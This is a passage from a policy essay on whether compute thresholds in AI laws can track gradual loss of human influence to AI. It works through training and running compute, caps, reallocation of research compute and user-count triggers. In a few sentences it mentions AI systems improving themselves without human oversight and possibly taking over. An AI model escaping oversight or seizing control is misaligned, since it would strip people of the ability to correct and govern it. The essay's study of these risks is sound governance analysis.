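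Training Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP by the simple formula. Meta used 16,384 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s. At 40 per cent of that speed, the run would have taken about 67 days. If another company ran the same chips for 67 days but reported a tenth of the compute, its report would account for only about 7 days, and an inspector could ask how it had used the chips for the other 60.

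The best-known critic of thresholds is Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) calls them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She notes that the best average score on one public leaderboard among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from 39 to 77 per cent in two years, and that Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed BLOOM, with 176 billion. She also objects that thresholds treat two models with the same training compute as equally risky even if only one has had safety training, and that no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26.

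Cohere, a company that such laws might cover, published a shorter version of her case in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). The paper argues that doctors use thresholds for low birth weight because they have clear evidence connecting weight with harm, while the evidence for compute is much weaker.

Hooker's comparisons overstate the problem somewhat. They are based on parameters, whereas the laws' thresholds are based on operations, and a small model may have trained on far more text than a large one. A crude filter is also tolerable when a second stage corrects its mistakes, which is roughly Heim and Koessler's reply to her. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, evaluators can test it and clear it. But this second stage can't catch a harmful model below the threshold, because nobody tests those models.

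Later evidence on those missed models has favoured Hooker. Erben and colleagues wrote that thresholds would stop working if developers could keep improving an existing model through post-training that used little compute, and in 2025 they saw no sign of this. OpenAI's figures on pretraining loss, published a year later, look rather like such a sign, because o3 far outscores GPT-4o at almost the same loss. The extra training may have used a lot of compute, though. Heim and Koessler had advised regulators to count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent to the total. A law that followed this advice today would leave out most of what separates o3 from GPT-4o.

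Hooker also argues that risk belongs to whole systems, a criticism that matters more for gradual disempowerment. Many products pass a task through several models, none of them very powerful. Suppose a hiring service uses one model to read CVs, a second to rank the applicants and a third to write the rejections, each trained with as much compute as Model B. Together they took 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which is over the EU's threshold, but each model is under it. Adding up the compute would not clearly help, because the total is no better a measure of how many people the service rejects. Even when a developer merges several models into one, Erben and colleagues would normally count only the largest.

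The filter argument is a good defence of using thresholds to guard against sudden dangers. But it depends heavily on the need to act before release, and that need is weaker for a loss of influence that takes years of adoption. A regulator worried about Model B could wait and see who used it. Choosing models for study also doesn't contain any risk by itself. Evaluators who examined Model A for biological weapons risks would learn nothing about the employers using Model B.

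### Early warning

New abilities usually appear first in models from the largest training runs and later in cheaper models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that people can use the time in between to understand an ability and prepare defences before it spreads.

The interval could be fairly long. Model B used a fortieth of Model A's training compute. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a new model trained with as much compute as Model B could match Model A after about two years (log 40 / log 6 ≈ 2.1). At the slowest rate in the earlier estimate, 1.8-fold a year, it would take a little over six years. Two years is a lot of time to find and repair software that is vulnerable to cyberattacks.

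A threshold gives warning of a new ability only if the ability first appears in a model above the threshold. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. backslashN then pointed out a problem for Plan A, a proposal under which developers could safely publish better algorithms because authorities would monitor every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. If leading models need so little compute, smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough, or may be already. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would give warning of more models than the American threshold of 10^26 does.

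Some of what people learned in the interval could help them prepare for mass adoption. If tests showed that Model A could handle a benefits claim from start to finish, a government would have a couple of years to decide which offices must keep staff who know how to do it. But the frontier laws don't require developers to run such a test.

Voluntary disclosures have a similar gap. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, covers how much of the company's AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. None of the three concerns its customers. The first two are still useful because an AI company is likely to hand its own work to AI earlier than most organisations do. If its engineers could no longer follow what their agents were doing, a ministry planning to hand work to AI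 agents would have good reason to hesitate.

A more basic problem is that employers can rent Model A on the day its developer releases it, so they can adopt it before cheap copies appear. That delay protects people against a criminal who needs a copy without safeguards, but it does little about a recruiter who will pay for the original. There is also no equivalent of a software patch to defend against a product that its users want.

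Distillation offers one more possible defence of the early-warning argument. Suppose Model A uses 500 billion parameters for each token and writes 100 billion tokens of training text for Model B. Generating the text takes 2 × 5 × 10^11 × 10^11 = 10^23 FLOP, which adds only 2 per cent to Model B's total training compute. Model B stays below the threshold but may pick up some of Model A's habits, such as refusing to help with weapons. It is hard to think of a habit that would preserve human influence in the same way, because even a model that always deferred to recruiters could still draw up every shortlist.

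### Stopping training may be easier than stopping use

Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of important decisions and encouraging norms against too much AI autonomy. Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with them about the danger but doubts that these remedies would work. He asks how a government would design the tax once nearly all income somehow came from AI. If the law forbids AI systems to own assets, people could act as fronts for them. A human supervisor who disagrees with the AI or slows it down is likely to lose the job, and countries that require supervisors will have to compete with countries that do not. If governments cannot agree to pause the development of AI, he says, stopping its deployment is "a way harder problem".

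Mowshowitz does not propose a limit on compute there, and he says he knows of no good solution. But someone who accepts his comparison could reasonably conclude that limits on training are the only workable way to slow gradual disempowerment. A few companies carry out the largest training runs, in data centres that are difficult to hide. Millions of organisations might adopt the resulting models, and each would have its own reason to keep using them. Unlike the filter and early-warning arguments, this one contradicts premise 4 directly.

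The case for thresholds depends on a cap that would forbid any training run above a certain size, however well the model behaved. Under a reporting duty, a developer who reports on one model can train another ten times larger the next year and report on that one too. Officials with the power to block models that fail a safety test would have no reason to block one that was safe, obedient and excellent at office work.

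A rough calculation shows how much a cap might slow progress. Heim and Koessler put the growth in training compute at about fourfold a year. If algorithmic efficiency also improves sixfold a year, effective compute grows 24-fold. A cap would leave only the sixfold gain, so progress, measured in orders of magnitude, would continue at 56 per cent of its former pace (log 6 / log 24). If efficiency improved only 1.8-fold a year, the figure would be 30 per cent. Both figures hold only if developers would otherwise have kept building larger models and the cap did not affect research into efficiency. A cap at 10^26 would not have stopped most of the Claude models released in 2026.

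A stricter cap, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, would prevent anyone from training another Model B, at least with today's methods. It would not remove existing models, including those already downloaded, so partial loss of influence would continue. But it could delay by years the far more capable machines needed for complete loss, which is the worst outcome. This possible delay is an exception to premise 4.

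Enforcement gets harder as the cap gets lower. Transformer doubts that any company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about how it trained it. But at the chip prices above, a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.4 million, and 1,000 chips could finish it in a month. A developer might also divide the work among several sites. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, the policy writer Dean Ball explains that if data centres had to identify large customers, a developer could learn from the rule exactly how small to make each piece. He notes that training across many sites is technically difficult and may never work in its most extreme forms. Erben and colleagues think thorough verification is unlikely without new legal powers or international agreements. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a government would have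 to watch a very large number of companies, which is also much of the reason deployment is so hard to control.

The limits that leading developers have discussed also have a different purpose. Kaplan wants to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, and Pachocki's condition for crossing a limit concerns how well developers understand and monitor AI. A well-understood, obedient model would meet that condition, and it is also the kind employers would most want. A cap meant to address gradual disempowerment would need another condition for raising it, such as evidence that institutions could adopt stronger models without people losing their say in those institutions. That evidence would have to come from the institutions, because testing a model could not provide it.

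### Separate rules for separate dangers

Defenders can argue that compute thresholds need not address every AI risk because other rules can cover the rest, just as speed limits cover a danger that drink-driving limits do not. Transformer describes the purpose of thresholds as catching "anticipated" risks, meaning dangerous abilities that models do not yet have but may soon develop. The essay acknowledges that thresholds are poorly suited to racial bias or fake sexual images, which need other rules. Erben and colleagues likewise argue that regulators should deal with abilities that spread to cheaper models mainly through other rules, and lower the threshold only as a last resort.

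This is the most convincing of the defenders' arguments, partly because it does not require premise 4 to be false. A threshold can fail to contain gradual disempowerment and still be a good rule about biological weapons. But the argument works only if some other rule addresses gradual disempowerment, and even the EU's rules on high-risk uses do not. The problem is the lack of such a rule, and abolishing the threshold would not create one.

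Thresholds could still do some harm by using up scarce attention. Hooker points to a severe shortage of government staff who understand AI, and Cohere warns that work on future dangers could draw people away from present ones. Neither shows that thresholds have had this effect. A regulator that examined only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, as Erben and colleagues recommend, would not need an enormous staff. Hooker's more modest request, that governments state which risks a threshold is meant to address, would take almost no work. It would also make it harder for legislators to present a frontier law as an answer to worries about jobs or dependence on AI.

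### Moving the line

Even someone who accepts all this might hope that a better threshold would cover more of the systems that matter. The main proposals are to lower the threshold, raise it over time, or set it relative to the largest training run. Kumar and Manning forecast how many models several such thresholds would cover. The table gives their medians, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

| Line | Model A | Model B | Forecast number of models |
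|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Covered | Covered | No forecast, but more than at 10^25 |
| 10^25 FLOP | Covered | Exempt | 165 by the end of 2028 (103 to 306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | Covered | Exempt | 81 by the end of 2028 (45 to 148) |
| A tenth of the largest run, now about 5 × 10^25 FLOP | Covered for now | Exempt | 14 to 16 a year (6 to 35) |

These numbers are very uncertain. Erben and colleagues' own projections of how many models would exceed 10^25 at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. Kaplan's disclosure also suggests that fewer models may exceed 10^26 than outsiders expected.

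Of these changes, only lowering the threshold to 10^24 FLOP would cover Model B. It would also impose duties on any start-up or university that could spend about $1.4 million on a training run. The lower threshold would stop working once a developer could match Model B with 10^24 FLOP, which would take about 11 months at the sixfold rate or a little under three years at the slowest rate. Legislators would then have to lower it again, and each reduction would cover more old models that nobody is worried about.

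Most experts who want to change the threshold would raise it. Epoch AI concludes that a regulator must either cope with a large number of models or increase the threshold over time. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26 immediately and reviewing it twice a year, because 10^25 would cover many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Their recommendation may already be outdated. If some of the most capable models of 2026 were trained with less than 10^26, the higher threshold could exclude some of the top 10 to 20 models that they want it to identify.

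According to Ball, a fixed line covers more companies as computing gets cheaper, but a rising one exempts abilities that were recently at the frontier and will soon be available in small models. Later versions of California's SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024, combined a compute line with a training cost of $100 million. This would have raised the effective line automatically, because the same money buys more operations every year. A rising line makes sense for a danger that exists only at the frontier, but it could exempt the models that matter most for gradual disempowerment, because employers may depend most on models that the line has already passed. If the line started at 10^26 operations and rose fourfold a year, it would pass Model A after six months.

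A relative line has the same effect and keeps the list shortest. Erben and colleagues also object that developers could not be sure in advance which rules would apply to them, that a leading company could influence the line through what it chose to disclose, and that the line would take no account of better algorithms. Hooker suggests a variant that covers a top percentile of the models released each year, ranked by an index of several measures instead of compute alone. An index could rank a small model highly if it performed unusually well. But if 1,000 models came out in a year and the law covered the top 2 per cent, 980 would be exempt however many people used them.

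Opus 4.8, the Claude model most popular with businesses, was probably trained with roughly 7 × 10^25 FLOP, just above today's relative threshold. If the largest run grew fourfold in a year, Opus 4.8 would fall below the threshold after about three months and Model A after a year. By then, Model A might be the inexpensive model that thousands of employers had started to use.

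## Whether running compute or total compute could track the risk

Raising the threshold, lowering it or tying it to the largest run changes which training runs it covers, but nothing that happens after Model B's release can make Model B cross any of these thresholds. Premise 5 is the wider claim that no other quantity of compute tracks the loss of influence either. The obvious candidate is running compute, which at least grows when more people use a model.

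### What the legal count leaves out

Model B was trained on about 8.3 trillion tokens, so its running compute overtakes its training compute once it has processed three times as many, or about 25 trillion. If 10,000 organisations each sent it 10 million tokens a day, enough for 2,000 job applications at 5,000 tokens each, they would use 100 billion tokens a day in total.

| Time since release | Tokens processed in use | Running compute | Compute that the EU counts |
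|---|---|---|---|
| Day of release | 0 | 0 | 5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 250 days | 25 trillion | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 5 years | 183 trillion | 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 5 × 10^24 FLOP |

After five years, running Model B has taken more than seven times as much computation as training it did, but its developer's legal position has not changed since the model's release. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) surveyed the thresholds in the EU AI Act, the revoked US executive order and Britain's emerging code of practice, and found that none of them attaches any duty to running compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed agreement is much stricter, but it also attaches no duty to running compute. Besides the ban above 10^24 FLOP, its thresholds, as Ruiloba Portilla lists them, are 10^22 for monitoring training runs and 10^23 for banning post-training. Pretraining loss, which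 Kaplan and Pachocki discuss as a limit, would not track running compute either, because it stops changing before anyone uses the model.

A simple fix would be to add a model's running compute over its whole life to its training compute. Model B's training used half of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so its combined total would cross the threshold on day 250. But Model A would be over the threshold before it had any users. A developer could also restart the count by releasing a new version. In July 2026 the companies in Ramp's billing data were paying for five versions of Opus, and a lifetime count would presumably treat each as a separate model. A lifetime total also can't fall, so Model B would stay over the threshold even if every organisation abandoned it in its second year.

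### Four tests for a substitute

A better measure would have to meet four conditions:

1. It rises as people lose influence to AI, and falls if they regain it.
2. A regulator can observe it.
3. It keeps its meaning as AI becomes more efficient.
4. A regulator can hold someone to it.

Training compute appeals to Heim and Koessler in large part because it is easy to observe and a developer is clearly responsible for it. But it doesn't track how much influence people lose through widespread AI use, and it is becoming a less reliable measure of capability as training grows more efficient.

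Even a crude proxy for lost human influence would be useful if it usually ranked societies, or successive years in one society, correctly.

### Aguirre's cap on running speed

One detailed proposal already includes a limit on running compute. The *Appendixes* to the essay *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) would prohibit any model that takes more than 10^27 FLOP to train or runs at more than 10^20 FLOP/s, until countries agreed to lift the caps. Models over these caps are at the top of the proposal's risk scale, above even systems that match human experts, act on their own and handle a wide range of tasks.

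The effect of the running cap depends on what counts as one system. Aguirre starts from a single output of a model and traces back every computation that could have changed it. The running rate is the computation needed for the next output, divided by the time between the two outputs. By this definition, two employers' copies of Model B count separately because nothing one copy does affects what the other writes, but a million copies that passed work to each other would count together.

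At 50 tokens a second, one copy of Model B uses 2 × 10^11 × 50 = 10^13 FLOP/s, a ten-millionth of the cap. Every employer in the world could run its own copy, and none would come near the cap.

But Aguirre also approximates the rate for a steadily running model as about the speed of the whole cluster of chips running it. A provider may serve thousands of customers from one cluster, so this approximation would add together the copies serving all of them. The appendixes don't make clear how to count copies that work independently. Counting them separately makes sense if the danger is one very large coordinated system, but the cap would then have no effect on a thousand employers who each give AI a little influence. If the copies are counted together, the cap becomes a limit on providers.

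Aguirre's way of counting training compute closes one loophole, because a distilled model's total includes the compute used to train the larger model that supplied its examples. If Model B learned from Model A's answers, its total would rise from 5 × 10^24 FLOP to about 2 × 10^26, above both the European and the American thresholds. A regulator might struggle to apply the rule, because ordinary web text now contains a lot of AI writing of unknown origin. The total would also stay the same however many people used Model B.

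### Totals for a provider or a country

Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing gives a rough idea of how large a provider's total might be. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and that serving customers accounted for an estimated share of less than a third. That is at most about $3 billion. At $2 for an hour of chip time and 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, as in the earlier estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, $3 billion would keep about 340,000 chips running for half a year:

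3.4 × 10^5 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP/s

This estimate could be several times too high or too low, because newer chips do more work per dollar and chips serving customers may run further below their peak speed. Still, it is close to Aguirre's figure. The same cap would be ten million times too high to affect a copy of Model B if a regulator counted each copy separately, but one large company would already be roughly at the cap if the regulator counted all its copies together.

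A provider's total has some advantages. It adds up small uses that no single employer would notice, and a regulator would know whom to hold responsible. It is also fairly easy to observe. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates cloud companies' existing billing records as usable now. The revoked US executive order relied on these companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, the same number Aguirre uses. Meters built into chips would be harder to cheat, but Ansari cites an estimate that they need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to become widespread.

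Such records show how much computing took place but not what it was for. It is hard to tell from a data centre's power consumption whether it is training AI or simulating the climate. It is even harder to tell from outside whether it is producing a loan decision or a film review, because the same chips can produce both in the same way.

A regulator who counted only the compute used by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would also miss most of the world's AI compute. The three together used only 20 to 30 per cent of it in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page. Cloud companies' records would cover some of the rest, but not an employer's use of an open-weight model on its own machines. Ansari treats models on consumer hardware as a limit on what regulators can cover. A small firm could screen job applicants on a laptop like Willison's, and no provider's total would include that use.

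A country's total AI compute could in principle include the laptops too. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China and argues that this lets it run more AI workers across its economy and, if necessary, its armed forces. This does not mean that Americans have lost nine times as much influence, because much of that compute trains models and some of it serves customers abroad. If a French employer rents an American model, the compute counts toward the American total, but any loss of influence is in France. A treaty could hold a government to a national total, but the government would still need some way to divide the allowance among its companies.

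### Equal compute, unequal influence

Suppose a statistician could observe every AI system in an economy. Let C be the compute that goes into one kind of use in a year, e the amount of work the systems do per FLOP, and w how much each unit of that work matters to the way society runs. The influence of AI is then a sum over all the uses:

AI influence = Σ (w × e × C)

Total compute is just the sum of the Cs. It determines AI influence only if w × e is the same for every use.

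Two hypothetical economies each use 10^24 FLOP a year. In both, models of Model B's size decide on loans, jobs and benefits, using 5,000 tokens, or 10^15 FLOP, per decision. Both also generate video, at an invented figure of 10^18 FLOP a minute. Each decision has an assumed weight of 1, and each minute of video a weight of 0.1.

| | Economy making mostly video | Economy making mostly decisions |
|---|---|---|
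| Compute for video | 9 × 10^23 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP |
| Compute for decisions | 10^23 FLOP | 9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Total compute | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Minutes of video | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Decisions | 100 million | 900 million |
| AI influence | About 100 million | About 900 million |

AI has nine times as much influence in the second economy, though both use the same amount of compute. If the first economy doubled its compute to make more video, AI would still have only about a ninth as much influence there as in the second. A regulator who ranked the two by compute would then wrongly rank the first as riskier.

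The weights are open to dispute. Kulveit and colleagues would probably give video much more weight, since whoever makes most of a society's films and news helps to shape what it values. If a minute of video had a weight of 1,000, perhaps because a large audience watches it, w × e would be 10^-15 for both uses, and AI would have the same influence in both economies. Compute would then be a perfect measure, but only by coincidence, and nobody could know that without first measuring w and e.

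The formula also leaves out what share of decisions a single model makes and what share people still make, but so does total compute.

Limiting total compute could defeat the limit's purpose. At the chip prices used above, a dollar buys about 7 × 10^17 FLOP, so a loan decision costs about 0.14 cents and a minute of video about $1.40. If a cap made compute ten times as expensive, the decision would cost 1.4 cents and the video $14. Many people would stop making videos, but few banks would rehire loan officers to save 1.4 cents per decision. When compute is scarce, people keep the uses that are worth most per FLOP, and these are likely to include decisions about people's lives.

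If the mix of uses changes slowly, a rise in total running compute will usually mean that AI's influence is rising. That is plausible over a year or two, so a statistical office could sensibly publish the total. But it is a weaker basis for a legal trigger, because it would also rise if employers let their models reason for longer about the same decisions, and it would stay the same if customers moved from casual chat to credit scoring.

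### What a cap can guarantee

Total compute can put an upper bound on AI influence even though it doesn't measure that influence. If no use has a w × e above some maximum, AI influence can't exceed that maximum multiplied by total compute, whatever the mix of uses. For ordinary office labour, this gives a numerical bound.

Treat one copy of a model of Model B's size, writing 50 tokens a second, as equivalent to one worker. It needs 10^13 FLOP/s. The number of worker-equivalents that 10^20 FLOP/s can support is therefore at most:

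10^20 / 10^13 = 10^7, or 10 million

A government could enforce this total without knowing who was using the models or why. This is a real advantage of measuring compute, and it depends on the same connection that Parrack makes between a country's compute and the number of AI workers it can run.

The figure of 10 million copies depends heavily on the assumptions, though. Software can work all 168 hours of the week, so 10 million copies could work as many hours as 42 million people on 40-hour weeks. Fifty tokens a second is 180,000 an hour, about as much text as a long novel. Few office jobs require that much writing, and at 5 tokens a second the cap would support ten times as many copies. But an AI system also has to read files and reason before it answers, and each token it reads or generates in doing so also takes about 2N FLOP.

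The size of the model matters just as much. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses about a twentieth as many parameters per token as Model B, so the same cap would support nearly 200 million copies of it. If Nesov's guess of 450 billion parameters per token for Opus 4.8 is right, the cap would support only 2.2 million copies of that model. If the cap applied to the chips' peak speed, all these figures would be 60 per cent lower, because the chips achieved only 40 per cent of that speed. Altogether, the bound could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

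Even an accurate bound on labour would do little about decisions. In the example of the thousand employers, Model B largely determines 50,000 hires a year. Suppose each job attracts 100 applicants and each application takes 5,000 tokens:

50,000 × 100 × 5,000 × 2 × 10^11 = 5 × 10^21 FLOP a year

Spread over a year, that is about 1.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or half the peak speed of an A100 chip. In an economy a thousand times as large, with 100 million hires a year, one model could make half of all hiring decisions on about 500 chips. A cap low enough to prevent this would leave no room for any useful amount of AI. The bound therefore matters mainly for complete loss of influence and hardly at all for partial loss.

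### How a fixed cap loosens

The bound also weakens as e rises, because each FLOP then does more work. If a country with 100 million workers caps its total running compute at 10^20 FLOP/s, then on the assumptions above, AI can do the work of at most 42 million of them. That leaves at least 58 million jobs' worth of work for people. How long this protection lasts depends on how fast the compute needed to do a worker's job falls.

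Most published estimates of algorithmic efficiency concern training, but they can be roughly converted to running compute. If developers shrink a model and its training text in the same proportion, training compute falls with the square of the model's size, while running compute per token falls in proportion to its size. A sixfold annual gain in training efficiency would then cut running compute per token by a factor of √6, or about 2.4, each year. *Small models, big threats* reported that model size fell by up to tenfold in a year, which is more direct evidence because running compute per token falls by the same factor.

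| Source of the rate | Yearly gain in work per FLOP | Time until the cap allows 100 million jobs' worth of AI work | Cap needed after three years to keep the limit at 42 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest estimate of training efficiency (1.8-fold) | 1.3-fold | About 3 years | 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Ho and colleagues (sixfold) | 2.4-fold | Just under a year | 7 × 10^18 FLOP/s |
| *Small models, big threats* (upper figure) | 10-fold | 4 or 5 months | 10^17 FLOP/s |

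Ruiloba Portilla estimated a 73-fold yearly fall in cost, which would shorten the protection even more, although cheaper chips may account for some of the fall. Benchmark scores may also improve faster than the ability to do a whole job.

Aguirre anticipates the problem and would let an international agency lower the caps as algorithms improve. This looks manageable at the slow rate, but at the fastest rate in the table, the cap for the whole country would fall to 10^17 FLOP/s within three years. That is the combined peak speed of about a hundred of the chips Meta used to train Llama 3.1. It is hard to imagine a government enforcing that cap or an electorate accepting it. The agency would also need to know how fast e was rising in real workplaces, which it could not learn from compute records.

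Premise 5 therefore holds. A compute total does not track lost influence, because it leaves out what the compute is for and how much work each operation does. Compute limits could still be of some use against gradual disempowerment, because a strict national cap that governments kept tightening could postpone the replacement of most human labour. But the cap would have to be far below the capacity that leading companies are now building, and it would sacrifice medical advice and weather forecasts along with everything else.

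### Moving compute from research to customers

The compute limits under discussion at the end of 2026 mostly concern research, and some of them would encourage AI use. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want AI companies to publish how they divide their compute and then devote less of it to making models more capable. They aim to slow the stage at which AI systems rapidly improve themselves.

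Dean and Larsen's method starts with a log of the chip-hours, model and user for every job on a company's chips. The company converts different chips into a common unit, and AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into categories. The company might then publish each category's share of compute every two weeks, with an outside auditor checking the figures. With extra safeguards, Dean and Larsen think the error could stay at about 6 per cent even if a company tried to cheat. They illustrate the change with two imaginary disclosures.

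| Use of a company's compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Improving capabilities, including customer use that feeds into training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customers get 2.7 times as much compute as before from the same chips. A policy that slows frontier development could therefore speed up deployment. The effect would be larger if the company were also growing. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion. If a company's compute grew fourfold in a year while it made this change, the compute for customers would rise almost elevenfold rather than fourfold. Compute for capability research would still rise by about a fifth, because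 20 per cent of the new total is more than 66 per cent of the old one.

Customers would probably use the extra capacity. Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, which suggests that a shortage of chips is limiting some use. With more chips, prices would tend to fall, making cheap models attractive for more of the high-volume work that governments and large firms do.

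This would probably bring partial loss of human influence sooner, because more organisations could afford to hand over more decisions. Complete loss might come later, because it requires machines that don't yet exist. On the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap on capability compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI systems from taking over, and would use it to set up stronger controls. The extra year would help against gradual disempowerment only if institutions used it to decide what to keep under human control. They might instead spend it automating with the models they already had.

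Other work on slowing AI also treats customer use as something to protect. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, under a regulator who limits how much service customers can lose. In the baseline case, if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, moving compute from customers to early safety research lowers it to 51 per cent without changing when new capabilities arrive. Gan counts all lost service as a harm, which is reasonable for someone who worries only about catastrophe. Someone who also worried about dependence on AI might count part of that loss as a benefit, so taking compute from customers would do less net harm than Gan's calculation implies. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, proposes guaranteeing customers a minimum share of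 compute, as Gan notes.

There is a reasonable argument for such a guarantee. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) exclude outside use from their definition partly because it spreads power and information about what models can do. If only AI companies could use the best models, influence would pass to a few people very quickly. Restricting deployment to protect people from dependence on AI could therefore make them more dependent on the companies that own it. Any limit on use would have to address this problem, and a single limit on total running compute could not, because it would treat a thousand small users the same as one large one.

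Other ways of slowing research treat customers differently. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) discusses a rule that would let companies do AI research only with models at least some number of months old. One version would delay customers' access to new models by the same amount, which would give employers more time to prepare for each new model but wouldn't limit how heavily they used the old ones. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, by the blogger felipecalerof, combines limits on research compute with a tax on deployment, and mentions mass unemployment as one possible reason to act. This proposal comes closer to the concern about lost influence, but the tax would apply only above a certain level of capability, so it might exempt Model B even while that model did a large share of an economy's hiring.

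The compute figures that Anthropic publishes are also about research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that in the week of 13 to 20 July, safety work took about 6 per cent of the company's research compute and research led by AI systems took about 12 per cent. Dean and Larsen's imaginary company has a similar split, with 4 parts of compute for other research and 64 for capability research, so other research takes 6 per cent of the two together. Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and could be important in any effort to slow it. Anthropic also plans to let independent evaluators check its measurements from inside the company.

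Both percentages are shares of research compute, so they would not change if Anthropic's customers doubled their use. Dean and Larsen's disclosure is better in this respect because it includes a share for customers. But that share would combine a bank's loan decisions with students' essays, and it could fall even as customers' use grew, if research compute grew faster.

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) wants auditors to check these reports. They would have to confirm that the company had sorted its known computing correctly and make sure that it had no hidden computing elsewhere. A limit on running compute would need the same checks. In Dean and Larsen's version, the underlying log would also record the account behind each customer's request, the model that answered, the number of tokens and, wherever the customer's contract allowed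 the company to keep it, the text. Those records could help an auditor work out which banks, employers and ministries were relying on a model, and for what, but the published percentages would not include that information.

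## Triggers based on users, firms, tasks and human influence

If training compute cannot track the loss of human influence, a legislator could base a trigger on something else, such as how many users a model has, the size of the company behind it, how long an AI agent acts alone, or how much people still decide. The table applies the same four tests to each candidate.

| Trigger | Follows lost influence | Observable | Keeps its meaning as AI becomes more efficient | Someone answers for it |
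|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users of a model or service | Partly | Yes, if they register | Yes | The provider |
| Revenue or research spending | Weakly | Yes | No | The company |
| Length of autonomous operation | Weakly | Yes, from the agent's records | Mostly | The developer or the organisation using the agent |
| Indicators of human influence | Yes, if well chosen | Partly | Yes | Nobody |

No candidate trigger passes all four tests. Triggers based on users, firms or tasks are fairly easy to enforce because each applies to one company or product, but this also means they miss a loss of human influence spread across many. Indicators of human influence come closest to measuring that loss, but they describe a whole country, and no company is responsible for a country's figures.

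### Counting users

The European Commission can already use reach as one of the grounds for designating a model below the compute threshold. Under Annex XIII of the EU AI Act, it presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market through its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. The Commission also considers the number of registered end-users, for which the annex gives no figure.

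If the 10,000 organisations that use Model B are all in the EU and registered with its developer, Model B meets this presumption even though it was trained with half the threshold compute. If instead a thousand developers each supplied a similar model to ten of those organisations, just as much work would pass to AI, but each model would have only ten business users. The count would also miss organisations that downloaded Model B and ran it on their own machines, since they would have no reason to register.

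The EU has more than 30 million businesses, so 10,000 is about 0.03 per cent of them. A model that reaches this figure is widely distributed, but its customers may not depend on it. A firm that opened an account and never used it counts the same as a ministry that uses Model B to answer all its letters.

The European Commission could add new thresholds to the AI Act, perhaps including one based on the number of users. But it says such changes are meant to keep singling out the most advanced models, and a widely used model with ordinary capabilities is not one of them.

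The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, has no such condition. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Hacker and colleagues consider it better designed for the future than the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, because a service stays covered as long as enough people use it, even after better ones appear.

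The Commission applied this test to ChatGPT on 31 August 2026. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with duties that include assessing and reducing risks to elections, fundamental rights and users' mental well-being (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The designation treats ChatGPT as a search engine, based on the 159.1 million users of its search function (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). It is not yet clear how far the duties extend to ordinary chat, which does not always search the web.

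These duties come closer to addressing gradual disempowerment than those in frontier laws do. Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI should have to assess how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects the visibility of news publishers, which influences who shapes a culture. Independent researchers can also request data from OpenAI to study such risks.

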